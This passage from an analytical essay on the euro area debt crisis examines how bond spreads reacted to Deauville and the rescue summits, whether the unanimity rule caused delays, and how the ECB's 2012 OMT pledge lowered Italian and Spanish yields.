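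Politicians' statements could also affect spreads. Economists matched thousands of news agency reports from May 2010 to June 2011 with the spreads of the weaker members. They found that remarks about bailouts, debt restructuring and the EFSF moved these spreads, which widened more when more euro area governments spoke at the same time. Remarks by politicians from countries with the highest credit rating seemed to have a particularly strong effect. These results fit a system in which any government could block a loan, because investors then had to take every finance minister's comments seriously, especially those of the ministers who would provide the money. But politicians also talk more about bailouts when bond prices are falling, so wider spreads may have caused some of the statements.

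### Deauville

In October 2010, Chancellor Merkel and President Sarkozy agreed in Deauville, France, that after 2013 a country that borrowed from the planned permanent rescue fund would have to impose losses on its private creditors. Such a rule needed the consent of all 16 euro area members, but the two leaders announced it while the finance ministers were meeting in Luxembourg. The news hit that meeting "like a bomb", according to Ashoka Mody's article for Bruegel, *The ghost of Deauville*.

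Irish and Portuguese spreads rose quickly over the following months, and many officials and commentators blamed Deauville. Some compared it to the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. The IMF held Deauville partly responsible even for Greece's problems.

Mody tested the accusation with an event study. Greece's spread rose by almost 150 basis points more than the trend of the previous 20 trading days predicted. The extra rise peaked at 50 basis points in Ireland and 45 in Portugal, in both cases on the third day after the Deauville announcement. In Spain and Italy it was negligible. Portugal's rise was about one and a half times the usual variation over four days, and its spread had made a bigger jump once in the previous 20 days. Irish yields averaged 6.44% in the five days after Deauville, below the 6.61% of late September.

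Mody thinks the rescue loans themselves better explain why spreads kept rising. Governments and the IMF expected to be repaid before private bondholders. Suppose a state owes private investors €100 billion and can repay only €70 billion, so each investor loses 30%. If official lenders replace €40 billion of this debt and are repaid first, only €30 billion is left to cover the €60 billion still owed to private investors, who lose 50%. The state owes no more than before, but its remaining bonds are riskier. Investors expected Ireland and Portugal to receive loans like Greece's, so they demanded higher yields on Irish and Portuguese bonds too.

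On these estimates, Deauville can hardly account for the rise of hundreds of basis points in Irish and Portuguese spreads by mid-2011. It may still have had a smaller effect that the estimates missed. Markets were already turbulent in the weeks before it, so almost any jump would look normal by comparison, and investors may have needed more than five days to work out who would lose money and when.

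The threat became more concrete in July 2011, when the leaders included losses for private holders of Greek bonds in the second Greek rescue. Italy's spread rose from about 200 basis points at the start of that month to between 300 and 400 after the summit, and Di Cesare and colleagues date the most dangerous phase for Italy from then. If the prospect of losses frightened investors, rather than the delay, an earlier decision would have frightened them just as much.

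### What a nine-day window leaves out

Event studies measure how investors react to decisions, so they can miss the damage from delay, which builds up on days when nobody decides anything. Suppose Italy's spread had risen by 3 basis points a day for 40 trading days purely because investors were losing faith in the governments. It would have gained 120 basis points without any announcement. A method like Mody's would have treated the 3 points a day as the normal trend and subtracted it, which would have hidden the damage.

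Investors also act on what they expect. If a rescue would lower a spread by 100 basis points and investors already think it is 80% likely, the spread will have fallen by 80 points before the leaders meet, and the announcement will lower it by only another 20. If the leaders agree on slightly less than investors had hoped, the spread rises, and a useful decision looks harmful. Kataryniuk and colleagues report that spreads tended to rise in the days before a decision, and think this reflected uncertainty about the outcome. Some of the fall on the day after a decision may therefore have reflected relief that the talks had not failed.

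Waiting could also do damage outside the bond market. Between the end of May and the beginning of December 2011, US money market funds, which lend to banks for short periods, cut their funding of European banks by 42%. A bank that is short of money lends less, so the economy weakens and the government collects less tax. These effects take months, so a study of the few days around a summit cannot measure them.

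These gaps in the method mean that delay could have done great harm, but they don't prove that it did. Event studies can detect strong reactions. According to research that Bergman and colleagues summarise, the ECB's announcements in the summer of 2012 lowered two-year Italian and Spanish yields by about two percentage points. The method's faults alone are therefore unlikely to explain the weak response to most summits.

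### Bad debts, weak banks and waiting

Greece's main problem was that it could not repay its debts in full. Its yield fell by 27 percentage points when private investors took their losses in March 2012, partly because new bonds replaced old ones. In Gödl and Kleinert's data, that one event accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the daily changes in Greek yields since 2007. Quicker loans would not have made Greece solvent. The delay in admitting that it was insolvent probably did more harm than the delay in lending, since officials insisted until early 2011 that Greece could carry its debt.

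Before the crisis, Ireland and Spain had lower debts than the average euro area member and collected more in taxes than they spent, excluding interest payments. Their problems came largely from banks that needed public money. Faster decisions by the euro area could have helped them borrow that money more cheaply, but somebody would still have had to cover the banks' losses.

The case for blaming delay is stronger for the months before May 2010, when investors did not know whether anyone would help Greece and distress was already reaching Portugal, Ireland and Spain. An early, credible promise of help might have limited the damage. But the effect of waiting is hard to separate from the effect of bad news, since the EU's statistics office was still revising the Greek deficit upwards in April.

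Italy is the most plausible case of a self-fulfilling run, because it could have sustained its debt at ordinary interest rates and its spread rose well above what its finances seemed to justify. But the slow ratification of the EFSF's new powers cannot explain the spread's peak, which came three weeks after those powers took effect on 18 October 2011. Even if the whole €440 billion had been available, the fund could have covered less than a quarter of Italy's €1.9 trillion of debt.

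## Was unanimity the cause of the delay?

Unanimity let any of the 17 governments delay a rescue. Germany's government did this the most, and Germany was large enough that it could have blocked a rescue even if approval had needed only 85% of votes, weighted by economic size. That rule would have stopped small countries such as Slovakia and Finland from blocking one, but their refusals did little to delay the money.

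### The case against the veto

Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, criticised the unanimity rule in a speech on 8 July 2011, *European democracies and decision-making in times of crisis*. He said that governments often took hard decisions only "on the brink of the abyss", and he described five drawbacks of waiting that long.

While governments delay, investors don't know what they will do and demand higher yields, and the eventual remedy has to be larger and harsher. Governments also adopt stopgaps, such as the lenient bank stress tests of 2010, which supervisors were already having to repeat. People tire of reform after several stopgaps fail. As an example, Bini Smaghi pointed to the narrow majority by which the Greek parliament had just approved further cuts. Politicians who need public support quickly also have to frighten voters, which frightens investors too.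 In May 2010, for example, German politicians defended the EFSF by saying that the euro was in danger.

He gave no figures for his claim that spreads rose whenever governments postponed a decision. He also thought the Greek loans would have been smaller if the governments had acted several months before May 2010. That is plausible, but the larger total agreed in May doesn't prove it, because that total covered two more years. All five costs come from deciding late, whatever caused the delay.

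Bini Smaghi linked the delay to unanimity by comparing the euro area with the IMF. European governments accepted majority decisions at the IMF but insisted on unanimity among themselves, although IMF members had never lost money in more than 50 years of majority voting. He also warned that the European Council, the meeting of EU leaders, risked becoming like the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, where any member could block any decision. "We know how it ended," he said. By 1795 the country's neighbours had divided it among themselves. The Polish comparison is harsh, because euro area governments did eventually agree on each rescue.

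Bini Smaghi wanted majority voting on how to run a safety net, as at the IMF, but not on transfers of money between countries. Governments would presumably still have needed unanimous consent to create the EFSF.

### Waiting for North Rhine-Westphalia

North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, held a regional election on 9 May 2010, a week after the finance ministers agreed on the Greek loans. A defeat would end the majority that Chancellor Merkel's coalition held in the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament. Her opponents accused her of putting off an unpopular loan until after the vote. But if voters expected the loan, they could punish her for it in advance. Schneider and Slantchev built a model to explain why waiting might have worked anyway.

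In the model, two governments face a crisis that is either mild and will pass, or serious and will get worse until somebody pays to stop it. The governments know which it is, but voters see only whether each government acts before the election. If neither acts and the crisis is serious, the two countries share the cost of a rescue afterwards.

Suppose staying in office is worth 100 to a government. A mild crisis does 30 of damage to its country and a serious one does 100. A rescue costs 80 if one country pays for it alone and 40 each if they share. Voters therefore want a rescue only in a serious crisis. A cautious government gives the cost of a rescue the same weight as voters do, but a pro-euro government gives it only a quarter of that weight. The table shows each government's payoff if voters will re-elect it whatever it does.

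| | Rescues alone | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious government, mild crisis | 20 | 70 |
| Cautious government, serious crisis | 20 | −40 |
| Pro-euro government, mild crisis | 80 | 70 |
| Pro-euro government, serious crisis | 80 | −10 |

The cautious government pays for a rescue only when the crisis is serious, so voters who see it act can conclude that it had good reason to, and re-elect it. The pro-euro government would act whether or not the crisis was serious, so voters learn nothing from its decision. If they already doubted that the crisis was serious, they will still doubt it and vote the government out.

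A pro-euro government that expects this gets −20 from acting alone and losing office, and −10 from waiting, so it waits even though the crisis is serious. The paradox in Schneider and Slantchev's account is that a government known to favour the euro finds it harder to convince voters that the euro needs rescuing. Two such governments cannot solve the problem by promising to act together, because each would do better to break the promise, keep office and leave the rescue to the other. The government acts only when the damage from waiting is large enough. If a serious crisis does 150 of damage instead of 100, waiting is worth −60, so the government acts and loses the election.

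Events in Germany followed this pattern fairly closely. Merkel had a reputation as a committed European. In a March survey, 76% of Germans opposed helping Greece, and most thought the crisis would affect them little. Support for Merkel recovered while she took a hard line. On 27 and 28 April, the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut Greek debt to junk and also downgraded Portugal and Spain, and the danger looked much greater. The German parliament approved the loans on 7 May. Two days later, Merkel's party lost 10 percentage points in the North Rhine-Westphalia election, and her coalition lost its Bundesrat majority.

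Merkel gave a different explanation, telling parliament on 5 May that lending before Greece had announced new cuts "would have had the opposite effect" to calming markets. Schneider and Slantchev accept that Germany at first held out for better terms, but argue that it had achieved its stated goals by 11 April, when the ministers settled the loan terms. The opposition was pressing the government to introduce the law, so the German parliament was not an obstacle either. In late April an official close to the EU's Spanish presidency said the leaders would meet to discuss the loans on 10 May, the day after the election.

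They also reject the idea that Merkel had simply misjudged the crisis. If the toughest leader in the euro area had honestly changed her mind, they argue, voters should have believed her. Yet 56% still thought the aid was wrong after parliament had approved it. But many Germans thought it unfair to pay for another government's overspending. Voters who objected for that reason would have opposed the loans however serious they thought the crisis was, so no signal from Merkel would have changed their minds.

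The election can explain at most three weeks, from 11 April to 2 May, of the 80 days the Greek decision took. Greece did not formally request the loans until 23 April, although it might have asked sooner if the lenders had seemed more willing. There is also evidence that voters did not generally set governments' positions. *Analyzing inter-state negotiations in the Eurozone crisis and beyond* (Frieden and Walter, 2018) reports that across the euro area's reform talks, public opinion did not shape what governments asked for, while their banks' exposure to the crisis did. This finding does not cover how quickly governments agreed.

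An election gave Merkel a motive to wait, and unanimity allowed her to make the other lenders wait as well.

### Who would give way first?

In January 2012 the economists Fred Bergsten and Jacob Kierkegaard predicted that "the games of chicken will end" in a decision on how to split the bill. In a passage quoted by The American Prospect (2012), they wrote that any of the available solutions would cost far less than an Italian default or the collapse of the euro.

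The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig explained the bargaining between the richer lenders and the countries in distress as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In his argument, as *Wait, see and hope* (Benczes 2017) describes it, each side most wanted the other to bear the cost. Its second choice was to share the cost, and its third was to bear it alone. The worst outcome for both was the break-up of the euro.

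Suppose the bill is €100 billion and a break-up would cost each side €400 billion. If both sides give way, they pay €50 billion each. If only one gives way, it pays the whole bill. In one equilibrium of this game, each side stands firm with a probability of one in seven. Giving way and standing firm then both cost about €57 billion on average, so neither side can do better by changing course. Both stand firm, and the euro breaks up, in one game out of 49. If a break-up would cost each side €1,000 billion instead, it happens in one game out of 361. A more expensive break-up is therefore less likely, but a side may still gamble that the other will give way.

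Schimmelfennig concluded that the burden fell mostly on the crisis countries and that the outcome reflected German preferences. The crisis countries were in more immediate danger, so they had more reason to concede. *Puzzled out?*, a study of the Greek negotiations, likewise finds that bargaining strength came mainly from being able to withstand a failure to agree. Greece still won small concessions because outside experts and rating agencies judged the harshest cuts unworkable.

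Benczes thinks the bargaining was a war of attrition rather than a game of chicken. He argues that no government seriously considered leaving the euro or allowing a disorderly default, so the question was when they would agree and on what terms. In a war of attrition, each side's position gets worse while it waits, but the side that holds out longest gets the better deal. Each side knows how much waiting harms it, but not how much it harms the other.

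Suppose another week of waiting costs a government €1 billion, and it would save €10 billion if the other side gave way. It should keep waiting as long as it thinks the other side has more than a 10% chance of giving way that week. Both sides can reason like this for months. This model fits the slow talks of early 2010 better than the game of chicken does, because chicken doesn't model how long the players wait. It fits the weekend of 9 May less well, when ministers had only hours and a market collapse seemed possible.

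Neither game requires each of the 17 governments to have a veto. The lenders and the borrower must agree on a loan whatever rule the lenders use among themselves, so majority voting would not have ended the bargaining over Greek spending cuts. It could only have stopped one lender from prolonging the talks after the others were satisfied.

### Vetoes and market pressure

In *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union*, Finke and Bailer tested whether formal vetoes or pressure from investors better explained what governments agreed. They scored each government's position from 0 to 100 on three questions: how much money members should transfer to one another, how strictly to control budgets, and how far to build permanent institutions. They then used different bargaining models to predict a compromise and measured how far each prediction was from the actual agreement.

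Some of the models excluded any compromise that a government would have considered worse than no agreement, because that government would have vetoed it. Some also gave more weight to governments that could borrow cheaply. Average ten-year yields in 2011 were 15.75% for Greece and 2.61% for Germany, so Germany would have had about six times as much weight as Greece.

The table shows how far off the predictions were, on a scale where the largest possible error is 173. The Fiscal Compact was a 2012 treaty that committed its members to balanced budgets.

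| What the model includes | Greek loans and EFSF, 2010 | ESM and Fiscal Compact, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vetoes nor market pressure | 78 | 59 |
| Market pressure only | 72 | 52 |
| Vetoes only | 67 | 50 |
| Both | 60 | 46 |

In 2010, allowing for vetoes improved the prediction twice as much as allowing for market pressure did. Finke and Bailer attribute this mainly to Austria and Slovakia, which opposed permanent institutions and so helped keep the first rescues temporary. They conclude that vetoes hardly mattered in the second package, because there were many possible deals that every government preferred to no deal. However, adding vetoes improved the prediction there too, and even the best predictions missed by a wide margin. Because they had only a few agreements to study, they present the results as case studies rather than a statistical test.

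Their results concern the content of the agreements, not how long they took. But content could cause delay later, since a temporary fund meant another negotiation and another round of ratification. If Austria and Slovakia were responsible for making the fund temporary, small countries' vetoes caused more delay than is apparent from the dates. The talks of 9 May 2010 suggest that Germany was responsible instead, because it refused to let the Commission run a large scheme under EU law.

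Finke and Bailer also examined two sets of laws on budget supervision, which governments could pass by qualified majority together with the European Parliament. Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain preferred the existing system but did not have enough votes to block a new one. Majority voting still did not make the process fast. The Commission proposed the first laws in September 2010, and work on both sets lasted until March 2013. These laws were less urgent than a rescue loan, so their pace is only a rough guide to how quickly governments would have agreed on a rescue by majority vote.

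### Agreement between two before agreement among seventeen

France and Germany often tried to shorten the talks by settling their own differences first. *Explaining Informal Policy-Making Patterns in the Eurozone Crisis* (Schoeller, Guidi and Karagiannis, 2017) traces one such deal, on the Fiscal Compact, from a private meeting to the treaty text.

Germany wanted every country to write a balanced-budget rule into its constitution or an equally binding law. France preferred looser coordination and some sharing of debt. In August 2011 France accepted the German idea and in return got a commitment to regular euro summits. On 5 December Merkel and President Sarkozy met in Paris to prepare for a summit later that week. Herman Van Rompuy, who chaired the European Council, then circulated his own plan, which relied on ordinary EU law. Merkel and Sarkozy rejected it within a day, in a joint letter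 dated 7 December.

The leaders' statement of 9 December and the first draft of the treaty a week later both repeated the letter's main points, some almost word for word. When Britain refused to change the EU treaties, the others chose a separate treaty, the alternative the letter had suggested. They had a finished text by 30 January 2012, 52 days after the summit.

Schoeller and colleagues explain why this kind of deal can save time. Two governments with opposing views have to compromise, and many of the others will already hold positions somewhere in between. A deal reached in advance also gives the larger meeting a text to work from. Without the two largest economies, the others could agree on very little. One EU official told the researchers that "Germany practically has a veto on whatever is happening at present", and that the others had to keep rewriting a text until the Germans accepted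 it.

Finke and Bailer doubt that the two countries dominated the results. The agreements between governments left nearly every member better off than no reform, and France protected weaker countries from stricter budget rules. But their data cover only proposals that governments negotiated, and Frieden and Walter point out that powerful governments can keep unwelcome ideas, such as far-reaching debt relief, out of negotiations.

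An early deal between the two largest countries would have saved little time if most of the delay had come from winning over the smallest. The Fiscal Compact suggests that agreement between France and Germany was often the harder part. But settling matters between the two first could also cause trouble, as their leaders' announcement at Deauville had shown.

### Would an 85% vote have been quicker?

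If the euro area had decided by votes weighted by economic output, with 85% needed to pass a measure, any country with more than 15% of output could still have blocked it alone. By the 2011 figures that Schoeller and colleagues give, Germany (28%), France (21%) and Italy (nearly 17%) would have kept that power, but Spain (11%) would have lost its veto. The Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Slovakia had 12.5% between them, so the other members could have outvoted all four.

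The table applies this rule to the main delays.

| Delay | Who or what caused it | Would an 85% vote have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| First Greek loans, February to May 2010 | Mainly Germany; Greece also put off its request | No |
| New contract for the EFSF, July to September 2011 | Ministers rewriting the text | No |
| Approval of that contract, September to October 2011 | Germany and Slovakia | By a few days at most |
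| Dispute over Finnish collateral, August to October 2011 | Finland | Yes, but Greece would not have been paid sooner |
| Two vehicles to multiply EFSF lending, October 2011 to February 2012 | Technical work and wary investors | No |
| Opening of the ESM, July to October 2012 | Mainly Germany's constitutional court | No |
| Amendment to Article 136, March 2011 to May 2013 | The Czech Republic, last to ratify | Yes, but the ESM opened without it |

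The Article 136 row assumes a similar vote among all EU members, since the Czech Republic was outside the euro.

Finland is the clearest case of a small country using its veto to get something for itself. Under majority voting, the other members could have outvoted it on the day the dispute began. Greece would still have had to wait for the second rescue, because leaders reopened the question of private bondholders' losses in October 2011, and the bondholders did not take those losses until March 2012. Slovakia's first vote against the EFSF's new powers barely delayed the fund, because the German law was not yet in force either.

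The other members could have outvoted Germany only if the voting threshold had been about 72% or lower. Even then, they would have needed German money, and Germany's constitutional court might have stopped the government from paying out sums the Bundestag had not approved.

The table may underestimate the benefit of an 85% vote, because it assumes that everyone would have made the same proposals and demands. The dates of events can't show how these would have changed. With three possible vetoes instead of 17, ministers might have proposed bolder measures, including a permanent fund in 2010. Fewer governments could have gained by limiting their own freedom to compromise, which makes agreement much more likely in the commitment model.

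The benefit could also have been smaller. Adopting an 85% rule would have needed everyone's consent, and in February 2010 there was no common fund to apply it to. Ministers also tended to seek agreement even where they could vote. An official told Schoeller and colleagues that there was a strong sense of having to reach joint solutions in the Council as well as in the Eurogroup. Some scholars see this preference for persuasion as typical of how EU governments now work. Hodson notes in *The New Intergovernmentalism and the Euro Crisis* that others regard the hard bargaining of these years as a difficult case for that view.

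A majority can also reject crisis measures. In September 2008 the US Congress voted down the government's $700 billion bank rescue, although no single state had a veto and the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed two weeks earlier. It approved a revised version within days. Bini Smaghi cited this vote and the dispute over the US debt ceiling, then under way, as evidence that democracies in general put off painful decisions. He thought the difference was in how outsiders reacted. Nobody took the vote in Congress as a sign that the dollar might disappear, whereas a failure to agree in Europe raised doubts about the euro's survival. The Slovak parliament was also deciding by majority when it first rejected the EFSF's new powers.

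### What the veto protected

A majority vote on rescue loans would have let some governments spend other countries' taxes. France, Italy, Spain and Greece produced just over half of the euro area's output in 2011. Under a simple majority weighted by output, those four could have approved loans to one another while Germany and the Netherlands voted against them and still paid part of the bill. The IMF's record of repayment therefore gives only limited support to majority voting in the euro area, where the countries most likely to need loans had a much larger share of the total than in the IMF.

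The German court's insistence on a vote in the Bundestag followed from the same concern. Under majority voting, foreign governments could lend a country's money over its own government's objection, and its voters couldn't remove them if the loan proved unwise. Bini Smaghi answered that late decisions also cost taxpayers more. If he was right, keeping control over each loan meant that taxpayers could expect to pay more.

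The risk of refusal may also have reduced moral hazard, as the no-bailout clause was meant to do. Benczes explains that the richer countries worried about losing credibility if they set the clause aside too easily. They justified the first Greek loans as a response to extraordinary circumstances and attached strict conditions. But Greece's record before 2010 suggests that the risk of refusal was a weak deterrent while investors still lent to it cheaply.

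Holding out helped the lenders get the conditions they wanted. Greece announced deeper cuts in March 2010 and again in May, while waiting for money. In Finke and Bailer's scores, the first package came close to the maximum for both transfers and budget discipline, although no government had wanted both. France and its allies got the transfers they had asked for, and Germany and its allies got the discipline. The stricter conditions were not necessarily better, since the lenders later cut the interest rates they had charged.

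Unanimity can make a decision easier to defend at home and more likely to last, because a government that could have refused can't say that others forced it to agree. A government that loses a vote may be tempted not to pay. Merkel, though, might have found it easier to be outvoted than to consent. She could have told voters she had opposed the loans, and Greece would still have received them.

The veto gave much less protection to the countries that needed the money. Each had to consent to the terms of its own rescue, but refusing meant running out of cash. Frieden and Walter give the example of Greece, where 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms in a 2015 referendum. But most Greeks were even more opposed to leaving the euro, and their government went on to accept another tough programme.

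## Did the ECB's 2012 pledge break the deadlock?

In the summer of 2012 the ECB offered to buy the bonds of troubled euro members without a preset limit. Germany's central bank opposed the offer but could not stop it, because the ECB decides by majority. Italian and Spanish two-year yields fell by about two percentage points around the announcements, and the ECB never bought any bonds under the scheme. But the ECB would buy a country's bonds only after the other governments had approved a rescue programme, which Germany could veto.

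### Twelve votes were enough

In 2012 the ECB's Governing Council had up to 23 members, so 12 votes were always enough. Governments could not easily punish members for their votes, including votes for unpopular bond purchases. Under the statute published by EUR-Lex, governors serve for at least five years and Executive Board members for eight, and they can be removed early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the requirements of the job. Finance ministers lacked this protection and risked losing office at the next election if they agreed to an unpopular loan.

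A governor who loses a vote must still help carry out the decision, because the national central banks have to follow the ECB's instructions. In September 2012 Mario Draghi, ECB president since November 2011, confirmed to a reporter that these banks would share the bond purchases and the risks in proportion to their stakes in the ECB's capital, according to the transcript in Draghi and Constâncio's *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (2012). The Bundesbank's share was about 27%. If the bonds had lost €10 billion, it would have borne about €2.7 billion, although its president had opposed buying them. A majority could not impose such a loss on Germany in the rescue funds.

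The ECB needed no guarantees or parliamentary votes to raise money, since it creates new euros when it pays for a bond. However, it had to buy government bonds from investors, not directly from governments.

### Purchases without a promise

The ECB had bought government bonds before. On 10 May 2010, hours after the finance ministers agreed to set up the EFSF, it announced the Securities Markets Programme (SMP). It apparently bought only Greek, Irish and Portuguese bonds at first, and held about €75 billion of them by July 2011. In August 2011 it began buying Italian and Spanish bonds as well. Its holdings peaked at €219.5 billion in February 2012, and almost half were Italian.

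Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimate in *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* that the announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year yields by about two percentage points, as much as the 2012 pledge did later. But the relief did not last. Italian yields peaked in November 2011, three months after the ECB started buying Italian bonds.

The ECB weakened its bond purchases by never announcing how much it would buy, so investors could not count on them to continue. Investors also expected the ECB to be repaid before them, and in March 2012 it did escape the losses imposed on private holders of Greek bonds. Its purchases, like the rescue loans, therefore made the remaining bonds riskier. The ECB also had little hold over the governments it was helping. In August 2011 it sent the Italian government a confidential letter demanding reforms, but it had no agreed way to enforce them.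 Some of the 27 people at the ECB, the German finance ministry and the EU institutions interviewed for *Leadership by Default* (Schoeller, 2018) described this as a major flaw.

In Germany many people thought the purchases broke the treaty's ban on central bank credit to governments. Axel Weber, the Bundesbank's president, publicly criticised them within days and resigned in 2011. Jürgen Stark, the German member of the Executive Board, resigned later that year, reportedly for the same reason. Euromoney's *ECB* describes a heated debate in Frankfurt at which the Berlin professor Markus Kerber accused the ECB of exceeding its legal limits. Neither the resignations nor the criticism stopped the programme.

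### Three-year loans to banks

In December 2011 and February 2012 the ECB lent banks about €1 trillion for three years, far longer than usual. Many banks used part of the money to repay shorter ECB loans, so the ECB's net lending rose by about half that amount (Draghi 2012, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*).

The loans helped governments indirectly. Suppose a Spanish bank borrowed €100 million from the ECB at 1% and bought Spanish government bonds yielding 4%. It could pledge those bonds as security for the loan and earn €3 million a year, as long as Spain kept paying. Between September 2011 and June 2012, Italian banks added €86 billion of their own government's bonds and Spanish banks added about €66 billion, while foreign investors reduced their holdings by €102 billion in Italy and €64 billion in Spain.

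In January 2012 Draghi said that the first round had prevented a serious shortage of funding for banks, ForexLive reported. It had a much smaller effect on government yields than the bond purchases did. Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimate that it lowered Spanish yields by about half a percentage point, the largest fall they found. Little of the money reached companies and households. French banks borrowed €153 billion and increased their lending to the private sector by about €15 billion, according to research that Krishnamurthy and colleagues summarise.

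The loans also made Spanish and Italian banks more dependent on their governments' solvency. If a government had to borrow to rescue its banks, its bonds lost value, which weakened the banks that held them. A column on VoxEU called this the "doom loop".

### From the June summit to the September vote

The leaders met in Brussels on 28 and 29 June 2012, days after Spain had asked for help with its banks. According to the European Policy Centre's *Post Summit Analysis* (2012), they agreed after Italy and Spain put strong pressure on the others. The Council of the European Union's *Euro Area Summit Statement* (2012) sets out a plan for a common bank supervisor involving the ECB. Once the supervisor was working, the ESM could put money directly into weak banks, so their governments would not have to borrow to rescue them.

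This was mostly a promise of later action. The leaders asked the Commission for a proposal and asked the ministers to consider it by the end of the year. In October officials were still working on the technical details of both the supervisor and the ESM's new power, according to the Oireachtas (2012). The summit brought Spain and Italy no lasting relief in the bond market.

On 26 July Draghi spoke to investors in London. He praised the summit as "a real success" and said that "within our mandate" the ECB was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro". He did not mention bond purchases.

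The reference to the mandate mattered because the ECB's main legal task is to keep prices stable, and rescuing governments is not one of its tasks. Draghi argued that part of the extra interest investors demanded covered the risk that a government would default, which was for that government to fix. Another part covered the risk that a country would leave the euro and repay its debts in a weaker currency. That fear raised interest rates in Italy and Spain whatever rate the ECB set, so he considered it the ECB's business.

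The Governing Council met a week later, on 2 August. It took no formal decision but gave its committees "guidance" to design a bond-buying scheme, with one member expressing a reservation. Draghi told reporters that Jens Weidmann, the Bundesbank's new president, had doubts about such purchases, and that there would be a final decision "where the votes will be counted", according to the transcript in Draghi and Constâncio's *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (2012). The Irish Times' *ECB 'to buy euro zone bonds'* took this to mean that he would first try harder to persuade the Bundesbank.

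The committees had five weeks before the Governing Council approved the scheme, Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), on 6 September and closed the SMP. "There was one dissenting view," Draghi said, without naming the dissenter. The Bundesbank soon made clear whose it was by publicly calling the purchases "tantamount to financing governments by printing banknotes" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Master Werenfrid's Challenge*, 2012).

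### What the ECB offered

The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) describes a process with six main steps:

1. A country asks the rescue fund for a full loan programme or a precautionary credit line. Either must allow the fund to buy bonds directly from the country's government.
2. The other governments agree on conditions with the country and approve the programme. The ECB would also like the IMF to take part.
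3. The Governing Council decides at its own discretion whether monetary policy calls for purchases.
4. The ECB and the national central banks buy bonds with one to three years left to run from investors who already hold them. They set no limit on the amount in advance.
5. The ECB takes an equal sum out of the banking system, for example by accepting deposits from banks, to offset the money it has created.
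6. The purchases end when they have achieved their purpose or when the country breaks the conditions.

The ECB also promised to accept the same treatment as private bondholders in a default and to publish its holdings by country every month. Both promises addressed complaints about the SMP. Draghi thought the conditions were the most important difference from the SMP. He said the earlier purchases had stood on "one leg", central bank money, and needed government action as a second.

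One reporter asked why purchases that served monetary policy should end because a government had missed its budget targets. If Italy broke its promises, the fear of a break-up would presumably get worse, and the ECB would have more reason to buy. Draghi answered that without conditions the purchases would not work and the ECB would lose its independence. But the threat to stop buying was hard to believe for a country as large as Italy. Several of Schoeller's interviewees also worried that a government might sign a programme, benefit from the purchases and then fail to carry out the reforms.

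### Why an unlimited offer can cost nothing

Suppose investors hold bonds with a face value of €500 billion, issued by a government that can pay its debts if interest rates stay normal. The bonds are worth 100% of face value if investors stay calm and 70% in a panic. A central bank offers to buy €100 billion of them at 95%.

The limit allows the central bank to buy only a fifth of the bonds, so if investors become nervous, each wants to sell to it before the others do. If everyone tries to sell, they receive an average of 75, because a fifth of the bonds fetch 95 and the rest fetch 70. Anyone who holds on gets only 70, so they all rush to sell. The central bank spends €95 billion without preventing the panic.

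If the central bank sets no limit on how many bonds it will buy at 95, every investor can count on getting that price and has no reason to sell for less. The price therefore never falls below 95, and the government can keep borrowing. That makes the bonds worth 100, so nobody wants to sell them at 95 and the central bank buys nothing.

This works only if the government is solvent and the offer is credible. If the bonds are worth 70 regardless of what investors expect, every investor will sell. The central bank will then pay €475 billion for bonds worth €350 billion and lose €125 billion. Requiring the government to be in a programme gave the ECB some protection against this.

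OMT was less definite than the offer in the example because the ECB named no price or yield at which it would buy bonds. Draghi said it would also watch spreads, volatility and how easily investors could trade. Investors knew the ECB could buy as many bonds as it wanted, but they had to guess when it would start.

### Two percentage points in six days

*The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014) measures how yields changed on the day of each of the three announcements and the day after. Two of the three economists worked at the ECB. The table gives the changes in two-year yields in basis points.

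| Announcement in 2012 | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| London speech, 26–27 July | −107 | −120 |
| Guidance to committees, 2–3 August | −69 | −87 |
| OMT terms, 6–7 September | −24 | −27 |
| Total (Italy's differs by 1 because of rounding) | −199 | −234 |

More than half of the fall followed the speech, before the Governing Council had voted on anything. Only about an eighth followed the decision itself, because investors already expected it. The voting rule may have helped them trust the speech. They knew that the Bundesbank disliked bond purchases but could not block them. A promise by the Eurogroup's president would have been worth less, because any finance minister could still have refused.

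Other economic news could have moved yields on the same days. To allow for this, Altavilla and colleagues collected 151 types of economic statistics and compared each release with what forecasters had expected, since only surprises should affect prices. They used data from January 2007 to February 2013 to estimate how yields normally responded to such surprises. Excluding the estimated effect of this other news, yields fell by 175 basis points in Italy and 209 in Spain.

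The size of the falls in yields depends somewhat on the number of days counted per announcement. The falls were only 85 and 77 basis points with one day, but 172 and 278 with five, so the yields did not rebound within the week. German and French two-year yields hardly changed.

Ten-year yields fell less, by 82 basis points in Italy and 115 in Spain before allowing for other news. On 2 August they rose, by 33 and 28 points respectively. Investors had hoped the ECB would buy bonds immediately, and Kovacheva (2012), in *Draghi*, described their disappointment. But Draghi had also said on 2 August that the ECB would concentrate on bonds close to repayment, and two-year yields fell sharply the next day.

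Altavilla and colleagues also used a statistical model of the four countries to estimate the effect on the wider economy. They estimated that three years after the announcements, output was 1.5% to 2% higher in Italy and Spain than it would otherwise have been, and less than 0.5% higher in Germany and France. These estimates are much less certain than the changes in yields. They assumed that Italian and Spanish two-year yields would stay about two points lower for all three years, and even then found a roughly one-in-five chance that the announcements had not raised output in those countries.

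### What investors had been afraid of

A yield can fall because investors worry less about default, because they worry less about redenomination (a country's return to its own currency), or because a market that had too few buyers works better. Economists call the last problem market segmentation.

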